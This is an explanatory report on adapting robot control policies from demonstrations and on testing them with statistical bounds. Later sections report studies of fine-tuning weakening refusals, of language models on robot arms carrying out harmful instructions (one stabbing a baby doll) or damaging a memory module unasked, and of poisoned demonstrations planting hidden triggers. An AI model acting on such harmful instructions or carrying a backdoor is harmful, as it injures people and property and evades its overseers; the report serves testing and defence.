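MT3 is predictable, but it does not react to events during the replay. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test it with obstacles in the path of the recorded motion, and they expect it would have hit them. In the café, a hand reaching into the rack after the replay had begun would be such an obstacle.

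### Adapting to changes in the robot's physics

Sometimes the task stays the same but the robot responds differently to commands, because a motor has worn out or the mug it is holding is full and therefore heavy. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy and its planned movements unchanged and corrects the commands that carry them out. Generating several plans and having a verifier choose one, as other methods do, doesn't help if the robot executes every plan badly.

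RoboAda infers what has changed from the robot's own motion. Let x be a command that the robot received, and let v be the command that the original, unchanged robot would have needed to move as this one actually did. A model trained on the original robot computes v from readings of the arm's position. For each direction of movement, RoboAda then considers three hypotheses:

- The robot is unchanged, so v = x.
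- The robot scales and shifts every command, so v = ax + b.
- The shift also depends on the robot's state, for example because a load appears when the gripper closes.

RoboAda gives more weight to hypotheses that predict new values of v well, then picks the next command whose expected motion is closest to the plan. If all the weight were on the second hypothesis, it would send x = (p − b)/a to produce a planned movement p. For a motor that moves half as far as commanded, a = 0.5 and b = 0, so a planned movement of two centimetres requires a command of four.

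In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested five policies with and without RoboAda under eleven physical changes, such as weakened joints, delayed commands and hidden loads. RoboAda raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9%. When nothing had changed, success rates with and without RoboAda were within four percentage points of each other. Keeping several hypotheses helped prevent RoboAda from making a policy worse. With random noise added to the commands, one policy succeeded 58.9% of the time on its own, 50.9% with a version of RoboAda that used only the second hypothesis, and 62.8% with the full method. The single-hypothesis version lowered success because it treated the noise as a lasting change.

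RoboAda sends the first group of actions without correction and needs four to six groups to identify a weakened response, so a heavy mug could fall before the corrections become accurate. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot and do not guarantee that the corrected control loop is stable.

Working near people may pose another problem. An arm that presses against a hand moves less far than commanded, and its position readings could look much like those of an arm with a weak motor. The correction for a weak motor is a larger command, which could make the arm press harder on the hand. The experiments involved no contact with people, so the café would need a separate force limit that RoboAda cannot override.

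### One set of weights, two demonstrations

Suppose the owner has two recordings, one (d₁) of her putting a mug upside down in the rack and one (d₂) of her putting it upright on a shelf. With the same weights θ and the same camera image o, the arm moves towards the rack when given the first recording and towards the shelf when given the second. The model is the same, but f(o, d₁; θ) and f(o, d₂; θ) are different functions of o and therefore different policies. A test with the first recording is evidence about the first policy, so the test record has to name the demonstration as well as the weights.

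*Any2Act* (2026) reports that a policy on a physical robot succeeded in 67.3% of trials when it received a correct demonstration of the instructed task. Success fell to 23.7% when the demonstration conflicted with the instruction, for example by showing another object or another order of steps. Success meant doing what the instruction asked, so part of the drop came from trials in which the robot did what the demonstration showed instead.

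In an offline test on six tasks, the choice among correct demonstrations made little difference. Five demonstrations of the same task led to average errors of 0.032 to 0.036 radians in the predicted joint angles. A demonstration of a different task raised the error by 0.020 radians, or 59%. This is somewhat reassuring for an owner who re-records the same task, but small offline differences can grow once the policy acts on its own.

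In a closed-loop example from *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a policy with fixed weights attempted a simulated task four times from the same initial state, each time with demonstrations from a different pool. It ran out of time with the demonstrations selected for their similarity to the current situation and succeeded with the other three sets. Chance could explain a single failure, but the example shows why an owner shouldn't assume that the most similar-looking recording is the best one.

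A correct demonstration can also be ambiguous. *ICLR* (2026) notes that the same movements may fit several goals in a cluttered scene. If the owner puts a mug in the left slot of the rack, the recording does not show whether she wanted the left slot or any empty one. Both interpretations lead to the same behaviour until the left slot is full, when a robot following the first would push the new mug into the one already there.

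Some systems select the demonstration automatically. HOST can store each video with its instruction and a picture of the initial scene, then retrieve the closest match for a similar request. If no match is close enough, it requests a new video. Chen and colleagues warn that as the collection grows, this comparison may fail to distinguish tasks that differ only subtly. MT3 has a similar weakness, since retrieval errors caused 22.3% of its failures on demonstrated tasks. In such a system, adding a recording of soup bowls could change which recording the arm later uses for mugs. The owner would have to test the collection and the selection rule along with the weights.

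### New recordings and moved cameras

If the owner records a new demonstration every hour, she gets a new adapted policy every hour. Sandhu and colleagues measured 14.8 attempts an hour for manual testing. If she tested nonstop at that rate, she would make fewer than 15 attempts with each recording before the next one replaced it. In eight hours she would make about 118 attempts, spread over eight policies. Pooled, they would be evidence about the adaptation procedure, like the vendor's 90%, and not about the latest recording.

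An engineer is better off keeping a recorded demonstration that has passed its tests and replacing it only for a good reason. If she makes a new one, she can compare it with the old one offline, as she would compare two files of weights. If the policy acts very differently with the new recording, she has reason to inspect that recording before using it.

A good demonstration can also stop working when someone bumps a camera, depending on which camera moves. Skild AI trained S1 with demonstrations filmed from other viewpoints, so the camera that films the demonstration need not match the robot's own. That training does not show that S1 will still work if the robot's own camera moves after testing. HOST's robustness tests covered changes in lighting, unfamiliar objects, a new scene and a person displacing an object during the attempt. These changes lowered success by 1 to 9 points, but the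 tests did not include a moved camera.

MT3 relies on a calibrated camera, whose exact position and angle relative to the arm are known. If the camera turns by two degrees and nobody recalibrates it, a rough geometric estimate is that an object 80 centimetres away appears almost three centimetres from its true position. The replay would then start in the wrong place, and MT3 cannot correct it during the motion.

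RoboAda would not detect that the camera had moved. The arm would move exactly as commanded, so its position readings would fit the hypothesis that nothing had changed. Only the plan would be wrong, because the policy computed it from a misleading image. The owner therefore has to record the camera's position with each test and repeat at least some trials after the camera moves, even though the weights and the demonstration are the same.

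### Undoing a task and approving one

The main advantage of in-context adaptation is that it leaves the base policy unchanged. If the mug recording works badly, the owner can remove it from the input, and the robot will compute its actions for plates exactly as it did before. Her old evidence about plates still applies if the other inputs and the conditions are also the same. In the HOST experiments, success on seven earlier tasks did not change beyond ordinary variation after the robot took on a new one. The policies fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations kept only 20–43% of their earlier success.

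This advantage holds only if the recording is completely removed. It may remain in the window of recent input or in a stored collection from which the robot can retrieve it. Removing the recording also doesn't undo damage the robot has already done, such as breaking a mug.

The disadvantage is that in-context adaptation leaves the weights unchanged, so a check of the weights would pass whatever the recording contained. Fine-tuning produces a new file, which the café's software can refuse to run if nobody has tested it. For in-context adaptation, the owner can partly solve the problem by storing each approved recording, locking it against changes, and allowing the arm to run only with those recordings.

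Even an approved recording may omit something important. Chen and colleagues note that a video does not show how hard the demonstrator pressed. Two recordings could look the same even if one person eased the mug into the rack and the other forced it. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) addresses this by adding a record of contact forces to the demonstration, which requires equipment to measure them.

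Approval is even harder when the demonstration is live. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 can sometimes reproduce a task immediately after a person does it by hand in front of the robot's cameras. Chen and colleagues suggest that household robots could eventually learn continually by watching the people around them. If the café robot learned this way, it might pick up a new task from a waiter who didn't mean to teach it, and the owner would have no recording to review before the arm moved.

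## What adaptation changes besides the intended task

An owner who reviews a recording can see which task the arm should learn, but not what else the adaptation will change. Suppose the base policy stacks 95% of plates correctly by day and 90% in the evening, under lamps. The owner fine-tunes it on ten mug demonstrations, all recorded in the afternoon. The adapted policy still stacks 95% of plates correctly by day, but only 70% in the evening. The evening drop is an off-target regression, a loss of performance in conditions where the owner did not intend to change the policy's behavior.

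An arm that had forgotten the old task would get worse at placing plates by day as well as under the lamps. If it had failed at the new task, it would drop mugs. Repeating the old daytime plate test would expose forgetting, and mug trials would expose failure on the new task. Neither would show that the arm now misplaces plates under the lamps, so that problem needs its own test.

### Paired tests of five models

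*VLA-Retain* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured off-target regression in simulation. The study adapted five openly available VLAs, each already fine-tuned on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, to one kind of disturbance per model, either a changed camera angle or noisy images, while keeping the tasks the same. It ran every base policy and its adapted version on the same 10,030 episodes. Each episode disturbs one of seven things: the camera angle, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of image noise or the layout of the objects.

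For each disturbance d, the change is Δ_d = S_d(adapted) − S_d(base), where S_d is the success rate in episodes with that disturbance. The target gain is the change for the disturbance in the training data, and the mean off-target change is the average change across the other six. Comparing each model with its own base policy matters because the models' overall success rates before adaptation ranged from 47% to 84%.

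The adaptation added a LoRA correction to the part of each model that processes images and left everything else frozen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Camera: target | Camera: off-target mean | Camera: off-target worst | Noise: target | Noise: off-target mean | Noise: off-target worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | +39.3 | +1.4 | −2.8 | +19.8 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
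| π0.5 | +22.0 | −0.3 | −3.9 | +10.2 | −1.3 | −4.1 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | +2.6 | −5.2 | −12.4 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −6.0 |
| NORA-1.5 | +28.7 | −10.1 | −17.8 | +45.3 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| X-VLA | +69.4 | −4.6 | −10.7 | +32.8 | −2.2 | −4.2 |

The mean off-target change was negative in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those the 95% confidence interval lay entirely below zero. Most of the average losses were small, but every adapted policy got worse under at least one off-target disturbance.

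The size of the gain on the target condition did not predict the losses elsewhere. With a changed camera angle, adaptation raised X-VLA's success rate from 19.6% to 89.0% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 55.2% to 94.5%. Under other conditions, X-VLA lost 4.6 points on average, and 10.7 on noisy images, while OpenVLA-OFT gained 1.4 on average. Testing only the new camera angle would have missed X-VLA's losses. Xu and colleagues repeated both adaptations with three random seeds and tested the results on a smaller set of 560 episodes. X-VLA's average off-target change was negative every time and OpenVLA-OFT's was positive every time, so the difference probably doesn't come from one unlucky training run.

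Success also fell when the disturbance was not visual. With reworded instructions, it fell in nine of the ten cases, by 3.7 points on average across all ten, although training had not changed the parts of the model that handle language. This is probably because those frozen parts receive the image part's output in every episode. If adaptation shifts that output, the frozen parts have to work with inputs unlike those they were trained on, regardless of the type of disturbance.

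Forgetting explains only part of this. Success on the original, undisturbed tasks fell by at most 3.8 percentage points, except for NORA-1.5 after camera training, which lost 13.4. The clearest case is InternVLA-A1.5 after camera training. Its success went from 98.25% to 97.95% on the undisturbed tasks, but fell from 53.0% to 40.6% when the starting state was altered. An owner who repeated her usual plate test after a similar update would see almost no difference, even though the arm now copes much worse when it starts from an unusual posture.

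An overall score can also hide the problem. X-VLA's overall success rose by 7.0 points after camera training, even though it got worse under five of the six other disturbances.

These experiments show that an update can raise success where it was meant to and lower it elsewhere. The losses in the café could be larger or smaller than these percentages, because the experiments took place entirely in simulation, used many more training examples than ten demonstrations provide, and adapted the models to new viewing conditions rather than new tasks.

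### Remedies that depend on the model

One remedy is to train on more kinds of disturbance. Xu and colleagues tried a mixed training set that covered five of the seven kinds. All five models scored higher overall than with either narrow training set, but each still got worse under at least one disturbance. The mixed set also improved performance under changed camera angles less than training on camera angles alone did.

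Another remedy is to move only part of the way from the base weights θ₀ to the adapted weights θ₁, using θ_α = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) with α between 0 and 1. This helped both models the researchers tried it on. With α = 0.75, X-VLA kept 59.8 of its 69.4 points of target gain, and its mean off-target change rose from −4.6 to zero, though it still lost 3.4 points on noisy images. OpenVLA-OFT gave up 2.4 points on the target and improved elsewhere.

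A more elaborate method penalises the model during training when the output of its image part drifts from the base model's output. This improved X-VLA's mean off-target change from −4.6 to +1.2 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, the same method turned a mean off-target gain of 1.4 points into a loss of 23.1, with a loss of 37.8 points when the background changed, and cut the target gain from 39.3 to 13.6. The researchers used the same penalty strength for both models, so a different setting might have avoided OpenVLA-OFT's losses. But a vendor who had seen only the X-VLA results would have had no reason to expect them.

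Physical trials also suggest that remedies for unintended changes need testing before they are trusted. *RAFT* (Grover, Kolobov and Shah, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of a two-armed robot opening a box and putting a toy inside. Across the demonstrated setup and four altered ones, plain fine-tuning succeeded in 35% of trials, compared with 29% for a method that merges base and adapted weights and 36% for one that limits drift in the model's image-processing part.

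### Fitting the demonstrations without using the camera

An adapted policy can also match its demonstrations without learning to use images of the objects. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA for a UR5e, a six-jointed arm common in industry. They recorded several datasets of 30 to 120 demonstrations, with tasks such as putting an apple in a bowl. Training accuracy quickly reached 1.0, meaning the model predicted the recorded action every time. When they replaced the camera images with black ones, training progressed in much the same way.

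An all-black image contains no information about where the apple is, so the high accuracy did not show that the policy had learned to find it. The demonstrations may have been too regular. Most came from scripts that moved the arm in straight lines between preset points at nearly constant speed, which could make many actions predictable without an image. A fault in the training code or the accuracy measure could produce the same result, and the study does not rule this out.

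Fine-tuning also markedly changed the model's outputs for images from a public UR5 dataset. When Hochedel and Lalonde tested the model on the same images before fine-tuning, its predicted motions had roughly the right shape but were about 30–40% too small.

The study reports no success rates, and fine-tuning may not be the only reason the model ignored the image. Before fine-tuning, the base model had already moved the real arm in much the same direction wherever the objects were, then stalled. Hochedel and Lalonde blame much of the trouble on the system around the model, including inconsistent coordinate frames, timing and image processing.

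The black-image test is still useful for the café owner. She can give the adapted policy a normal image, a black one and one with the mug moved, and compare its actions. She should not let the arm move if the actions barely differ, but even if they do differ, the policy may be responding to the wrong thing. In another of Hochedel and Lalonde's tests, the predicted motion changed only moderately when noise nearly hid a green cloth, and changed more when the noise also brightened the image.

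### Why a few demonstrations leave so much open

Suppose the owner's ten demonstrations all use white mugs, with the tray in the same place on an empty counter. A policy that picks up mugs fits them perfectly, but so does one that picks up white objects or one that reaches for the tray's usual spot. All three policies have the same training loss and would get the same score in an offline test on similar recordings. They behave differently only when a blue mug appears or someone moves the tray.

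The demonstrations also never include a person's hand, so a policy can fit the data equally well whether or not it stops for one. Even if the base policy stopped for hands, the loss doesn't reward the adapted policy for continuing to do so.

Many different policies can fit the same small set of demonstrations. For example, ten demonstrations of 200 steps each, with seven numbers per action, give 14,000 numbers to match. The smallest correction that Syed and colleagues trained on the xArm-7 had 3.1 million weights. If the actions depended linearly on those weights, there would be at least 3,086,000 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the fit. A real network isn't linear, but it still has far more weights than numbers to match. Because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, the demonstrations constrain the policy even less than this rough count suggests. The base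 weights and the details of training determine which of the fitting policies the owner gets.

Grover and colleagues adapted a base policy to a pick-and-place task on a physical DROID robot, a standard single-arm research setup, using 50 demonstrations. One version used plain fine-tuning. The other, RAFT, first learned to describe the relevant objects and motions in the same demonstrations, using annotations from another AI model, and then learned the actions. The two policies performed almost equally well in the demonstrated setup, where plain fine-tuning succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and RAFT in 63%. The difference appeared only when the researchers changed the colours of the toys, added other objects or changed the tabletop. Over 68 such trials, plain fine-tuning succeeded in 27.9% and RAFT in 75.0%.

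This result shows that policies with similar scores in familiar conditions can behave very differently in unfamiliar ones. It does not show that plain fine-tuning caused an off-target regression. That would require the base policy's success rate under the same changes, because a policy may do badly with new colours only because it never learned the task with them.

Small choices in the adaptation procedure can also have large effects. On a simulated pick-and-place task, RAFT averaged 83% success and plain fine-tuning 80%. When Grover and colleagues kept updating the part that had learned the descriptions while the policy learned actions, the average fell to 74%.

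### "The weights barely changed, so the old tests still hold"

An owner might hope to avoid repeating her tests by measuring how much the weights changed. GEN-1.5's ten gradient steps, for instance, moved its weights by less than 0.15%. The argument needs four premises:

1. The adapted weights are close to the base weights.
2. Policies with close weights choose close actions.
3. Close actions lead to the same outcomes.
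4. The old tests covered the conditions that matter now.

The premise that a policy's weights stay close to their original values after adaptation is easy to check and often true. But a small average change can hide a large change in one part of the network. A small change in weights is also weaker evidence of similar behaviour than it seems, because in-context adaptation changes what the arm does without changing any weights.

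**Close actions.** A small change in a policy's weights can cause a much larger relative change in its output. For example, suppose a single output y = w · x is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplied by weights of size 0.01 with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, so y typically has a size of about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If every weight then changes by 0.15% of its size, or 0.000015, and each change has the same sign as its input, the changes add up. The output moves by 10,000 × 0.000015 = 0.15, or about 15% of its typical size.

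The alignment in this example is realistic because, for an output of this form, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of x. Training therefore changes the weights in the pattern that moves the output most. On a different input x′, the output moves in proportion to x · x′, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. A picture of plates on the counter shares most of its pixels with a picture of mugs on the same counter, so training on mugs can shift the arm's actions around plates. A network with many layers can amplify or dampen this effect.

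The WIZARD experiments showed this sensitivity in practice. Xu and colleagues tested whether training a smaller part of the network does less damage elsewhere. When they trained only the connector, which passes visual information to the rest of the model, X-VLA lost 13.3 points with reworded instructions, compared with 6.6 when they trained the connector and the image encoder together. Training the connector alone also produced only about half the target gain. A method that trains fewer weights may change each of them more, so this isn't a direct test of small weight changes.

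Small differences in action sometimes leave the outcome unchanged, because the policy sees the result and corrects it. They can also grow, as in the problems that Simchowitz and colleagues studied. Some outcomes have sharp thresholds, so a gripper that closes three millimetres further left may miss the handle. Average success rates vary less than individual results, and in *VLA-Retain* several models lost only a point or two on average. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on what happens in the failed attempts.

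Old tests usually cover ordinary conditions, where InternVLA-A1.5 showed almost no loss. Even if adaptation had changed nothing else, the owner's plate tests would not cover half-full mugs or a rack that people reach into.

A small weight change is therefore some reason to expect that the arm will still handle plates in familiar conditions, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. To rely on old results without repeating the tests, the owner would need a bound on how much a given weight change can alter the policy's actions. Some formal proofs provide such a bound for limited changes. Otherwise, she can compare the two policies' actions offline to find which cases to test again.

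### Whether adaptation weakens refusals

Developers train many general-purpose AI models to refuse harmful requests. VLAs are usually built on models that process images and language, so further training could weaken these refusals without affecting any measure of task success.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found this kind of damage in Gemma3-4B, a model with four billion weights that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers, and its answers on many other subjects became harmful too. Another AI model scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. On questions about ordinary images, the average score rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 afterwards.

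The result depended heavily on whether the test included images. With the smallest LoRA correction (rank 8), the fine-tuned model scored 39.1 on questions with images and only 1.2 on text-only questions. A tester who used only text would have concluded that the model was fine. A robot acts on camera images, so its safety tests need to include them.

Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only a tenth of the training examples were harmful. This figure warrants some caution because both the score and its margin of error match the rank-8 result to two decimal places, even though the two experiments had different settings. The scores are based on the worst of three answers to each question and are not refusal rates.

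The café owner's mug demonstrations contain nothing like this material. Gulati and Raval cite earlier work in which harmless training data also weakened a model's safety behaviour, but their own experiment used deliberately harmful data and tested one model, without a robot. It shows that narrow training can cause broad damage, but not how often ordinary demonstrations do so.

The damage was also hard to repair. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced the score from 70.7 to 40.8, still far above the original 1.4. If the owner finds that an update has damaged the policy's safety behaviour, she should restore the saved base weights instead of trying to repair it with more training.

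### Refusals before any adaptation

A robot's control model may refuse few harmful requests even before adaptation. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboHarm, a set of harmful instructions for robots, and tested seven leading language models on it. The models refused 73% of the requests sent as text. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused only 18–25%, even when the researchers told them what the objects were.

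The results on a physical robot were similar. Six models that controlled the position of the gripper refused 18% of 612 trials, and three that controlled the joints directly refused 41% of 252. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its physical trials.

The transcripts suggest several reasons why models did not refuse. Some did not detect the hazard, some identified it without working out the consequences, and some recognised the danger but acted anyway. Refusals often came from uncertainty about what an object was, so a clearer image could remove them.

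*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) cites RoboHarm's physical trials of GPT-6 Astra, which refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60. It stabbed a baby doll in 17 of 20 attempts. The 100 trials covered few distinct situations. Twenty repeated the doll task, and if the other tasks were also attempted 20 times each, there were only five tasks. Repeating a scene measures the model's behaviour in that scene more precisely, but reveals little about how it would respond to another scene or a differently worded instruction.

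Because these refusal rates are so low, almost any update would pass a before-and-after test for regressions. If a base policy refuses 2% of harmful instructions, adaptation can lower the rate by at most two percentage points. The owner needs a fixed requirement, such as stopping whenever a hand is in the rack, in addition to a comparison with the base policy.

She should also record whether the robot refused or merely failed. In a separate experiment with three household tasks, *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 trials but completed the harm in only four, so something other than a refusal prevented it in the other eleven. Adaptation that made such a robot more skilful could make it more dangerous without changing its refusal rate.

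Harm can also result from an innocent instruction. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real arm in five tasks. In two of them, a computer memory module was clearly visible to the wrist camera. The model wiped it with a wet tissue in one task and poured water over it in the other, without warning the user. Each task had only one trial, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. But café counters often have phones and card readers on them, and a policy may pass every mug test without being tested on whether it notices them.

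All these experiments used general-purpose models to control robots, not VLAs adapted from demonstrations. A VLA that outputs only movements may have no way to refuse except by staying still, so tests of such a policy should record what the arm does near a hazard instead of counting spoken or written refusals.

### Poisoned demonstrations

Someone may also plant a fault on purpose. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) reports that a small share of altered demonstrations can teach a policy to misbehave when a particular cue is present and perform normally otherwise. The cue can be an ordinary object in the scene. LoRA doesn't prevent such an attack, even though it leaves the original weights fixed.

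Ordinary success tests are bad at finding such a fault because they rarely include the cue. If each rollout independently has probability p of including the cue, the probability that at least one of n rollouts includes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, a hundred rollouts have only about a 9.5% chance of including the cue. If the cue never occurs in the test area, running more rollouts there doesn't help.

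Unlike a company with a million demonstrations, the café owner can watch all ten of hers. She should know who recorded each one, keep the files locked and compare the recorded movements with what she sees. This would catch a demonstration that is visibly wrong, but the survey also describes altered demonstrations that look harmless individually. To look for these, she can adapt the policy ten times, leaving out a different demonstration each time, and compare the resulting actions on a varied set of images. If leaving one out changes the policy sharply, she should examine that demonstration more closely. It may still be harmless, since random choices in training also produce different policies.

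A tester can also vary the objects on the counter, the wording of the instruction and the arm's starting posture, and look for sudden changes in the policy's actions. Testers can do most of this safely offline, using edited images. An abrupt change when a harmless object appears is a reason to stop and investigate, whether the cause is an attack or an accident of training. Finding no such changes doesn't show that the policy has no hidden triggers, because there are far more possible cues than anyone can try.

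Comparing the adapted policy with the base policy can also miss a fault that the base policy already had when the vendor supplied it, because both versions may react to the cue in the same way. The owner therefore also needs to know where the base policy came from, and to judge the adapted policy's actions against what the arm should do.

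## What a small number of physical trials can show

Offline checks can expose suspicious actions, but they don't measure how often the arm gets a mug into the rack. Suppose the café owner runs the adapted policy 20 times and it loads all 20 mugs. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in the long run would do the same about one time in eight, so she can't conclude that hers will never drop one.

### Confidence bounds on a success rate

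A 95% lower confidence bound on the long-run success rate, p, is a number L that the owner computes from her test results by a fixed rule. If she repeated the whole test many times, L would be at or below p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. The 95% describes how reliable the rule is, not the probability that this particular policy is good.

If the trials are independent, a policy with success rate p has probability pⁿ of succeeding in all n of them. When every trial succeeds, the lower bound L is the success rate at which this probability equals the accepted error α, so Lⁿ = α and L = α^(1/n). Any policy with a success rate below L would have had less than an α chance of such a good result. For 20 successes and α = 0.05, L is 86.1%. Statisticians often report a two-sided 95% interval, which also has an upper limit and allows an error of 2.5% on each side. Its lower limit here is 0.025^(1/20),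 or 83.2%, so the owner's perfect record is compatible with a policy that drops one mug in six.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to tests with failures. It is the success rate at which the probability of at least the observed number of successes is α. One dropped mug in 20 lowers the two-sided bound from 83.2% to 75.1%.

The owner can use the same reasoning to work out how many trials she needs to show that a failure rate is below some limit q. If no trial fails, she needs the smallest n for which (1 − q)ⁿ is at most 0.05. The table assumes each trial takes five minutes, including the time to put the mug back.

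| Limit on the failure rate | Trials with no failure | Hours | Trials with one failure | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 | 46 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 59 | 4.9 | 93 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 299 | 24.9 | 473 | 39.4 |

A failure rate below 1% may be acceptable for dropping mugs, but not for hitting someone's hand. An arm that loads 200 mugs a day and hits someone on 1% of loads would do so twice a day. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a contact, or 104 days of testing around the clock. Some methods need fewer physical trials because they add simulated ones, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

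Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, computed such bounds for a policy that had learned from demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. In the demonstrations, the cup was the only object on the table. With non-red objects added, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, giving a 95% lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, giving a bound of 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy under the conditions of the first test but not the second.

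Their bound is tighter than Clopper–Pearson because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which removes the slack that comes from counting in whole numbers. This works well on average, but for a single decision the owner is better off with the plain Clopper–Pearson bound. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the randomized lower bound would be 100% for one random draw in twenty.

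### Comparing the adapted policy with the base policy

A comparison takes more trials than a bound on one policy, because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose the base policy correctly stacks 60% of awkwardly placed plates and the adapted policy 70%. A standard approximation for the number of trials with each policy is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

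where p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The constant 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The result is about 356 trials with each policy, or 59 hours of testing in total. Telling 65% from 70% takes almost 1,400 trials each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

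Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested Octo, a pretrained robot policy, on putting a carrot on a plate with a physical arm. It succeeded in 68 of 100 trials when each trial had a 20% chance of including distracting objects, and in 59 of 100 when the chance was 40%. They could not establish that the nine-point gap was real with any of the statistical tests they tried. They estimate that even a nearly ideal test would need about 500 trials in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

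An inconclusive comparison is not evidence that two policies are equally good. This matters for off-target regressions, where the owner hopes to find no difference. If she runs each policy on 20 plates, she will probably find no significant drop even if the adapted policy is five percentage points worse. She should instead decide how large a loss she could accept and test whether the actual loss is smaller. If both policies really stack 95% of plates correctly, it takes about 235 trials with each to show that the adapted policy is less than five points worse, with a 5% error rate and 80% power.

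### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when the answer becomes obvious early, but the owner can't simply stop when she likes the results. Suppose she requires a success rate above 90% and plans 29 trials. One fails, so she extends the test to 46 trials, the number in the table for one failure. Either plan alone would have less than a 5% chance of accepting a policy that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. Extending the test after one failure raises that chance to 7.2%, because a policy that fails the first plan can still pass the second.

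A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the data. In STEP, proposed by Snyder and colleagues, the evaluator first chooses the error rate α and the maximum number of trials for each policy. Before any trial, a computer calculates whether each possible pair of success counts at each stage should lead the evaluator to declare the new policy better, declare the old one better, or continue. It makes the sets of results that stop the test as large as possible while keeping the total chance of a false verdict within α. In the published experiments, the permitted error builds up evenly, so an α of 5% spread over 100 stages adds 0.05 percentage points at each stage.

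The researchers applied STEP to physical trials they had already recorded. One comparison was between an early and a late version of a towel-folding policy from the same training run, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials with each. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it would have stopped after 23, so a higher maximum adds few trials when the difference in success rates is large. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than two earlier sequential tests, which needed 554 and 578. On the carrot task, STEP used all 100 trials without reaching a conclusion.

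*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) presents N-SCORE, a sequential test that also accepts partial credit, such as half a point for lifting the mug. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better, with a starting stake of 1. After each pair of trials, the stake X becomes X(1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1. The bet size ξ, also between 0 and 1, may depend only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The owner can therefore check the stake after every pair and stop once it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, the stake reaches 20 after eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds, provided the old policy never scores higher in any other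 pair.

On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that count only success and failure. But a comparison based on partial credit may not favor the policy that succeeds more often. A policy that carries every mug to the rack and then drops it could score higher than one that loads half the mugs and leaves the rest on the tray.

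### Bounds on bad outcomes

Two policies with the same success rate can fail in different ways. One may leave a mug on the tray, while the other slams it into the rack. If the owner records the peak force in each trial, she can bound that force's value at risk, the level it stays at or below with a chosen probability τ. With τ = 0.9, this is the force that 90% of trials do not exceed.

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) give an upper bound that assumes nothing about how the forces are distributed. They designed it for simulated rollouts but note that it also applies to repeated trials on a physical robot. The owner takes the kth smallest of her n measurements as the bound. She chooses the smallest k for which n trials, each with success probability τ, have at least a 95% chance of producing fewer than k successes.

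With 29 trials and τ = 0.9, the bound is the largest force she measured. It can be too low only if all 29 measurements fell below the true value at risk, which has probability at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 46 trials, she can use the second-largest force. To bound the level that 99% of trials stay within, she needs at least 299 trials, as before, because the calculation is the same.

Value at risk ignores how bad the worst 10% of trials are. Conditional value at risk is the average over that worst 10%, but the owner can bound it only if she knows a maximum that the force can't exceed. Without one, a blow too rare to appear in her trials could be hard enough to raise the average by any amount. A hardware limit on the arm's force could provide that maximum, but the bound would still be loose, because with 600 trials and τ = 0.9, about half of its weight falls on the assumed maximum.

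These bounds also become unreliable when someone computes them for several policies and keeps the best. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies whose bounds differ by luck, so the lowest bound probably comes from an unusually lucky set of rollouts. If each of m independent bounds holds with probability 1 − δ, the selected bound may hold with probability only (1 − δ)ᵐ. Computing each bound with the stricter error rate 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m) corrects for this.

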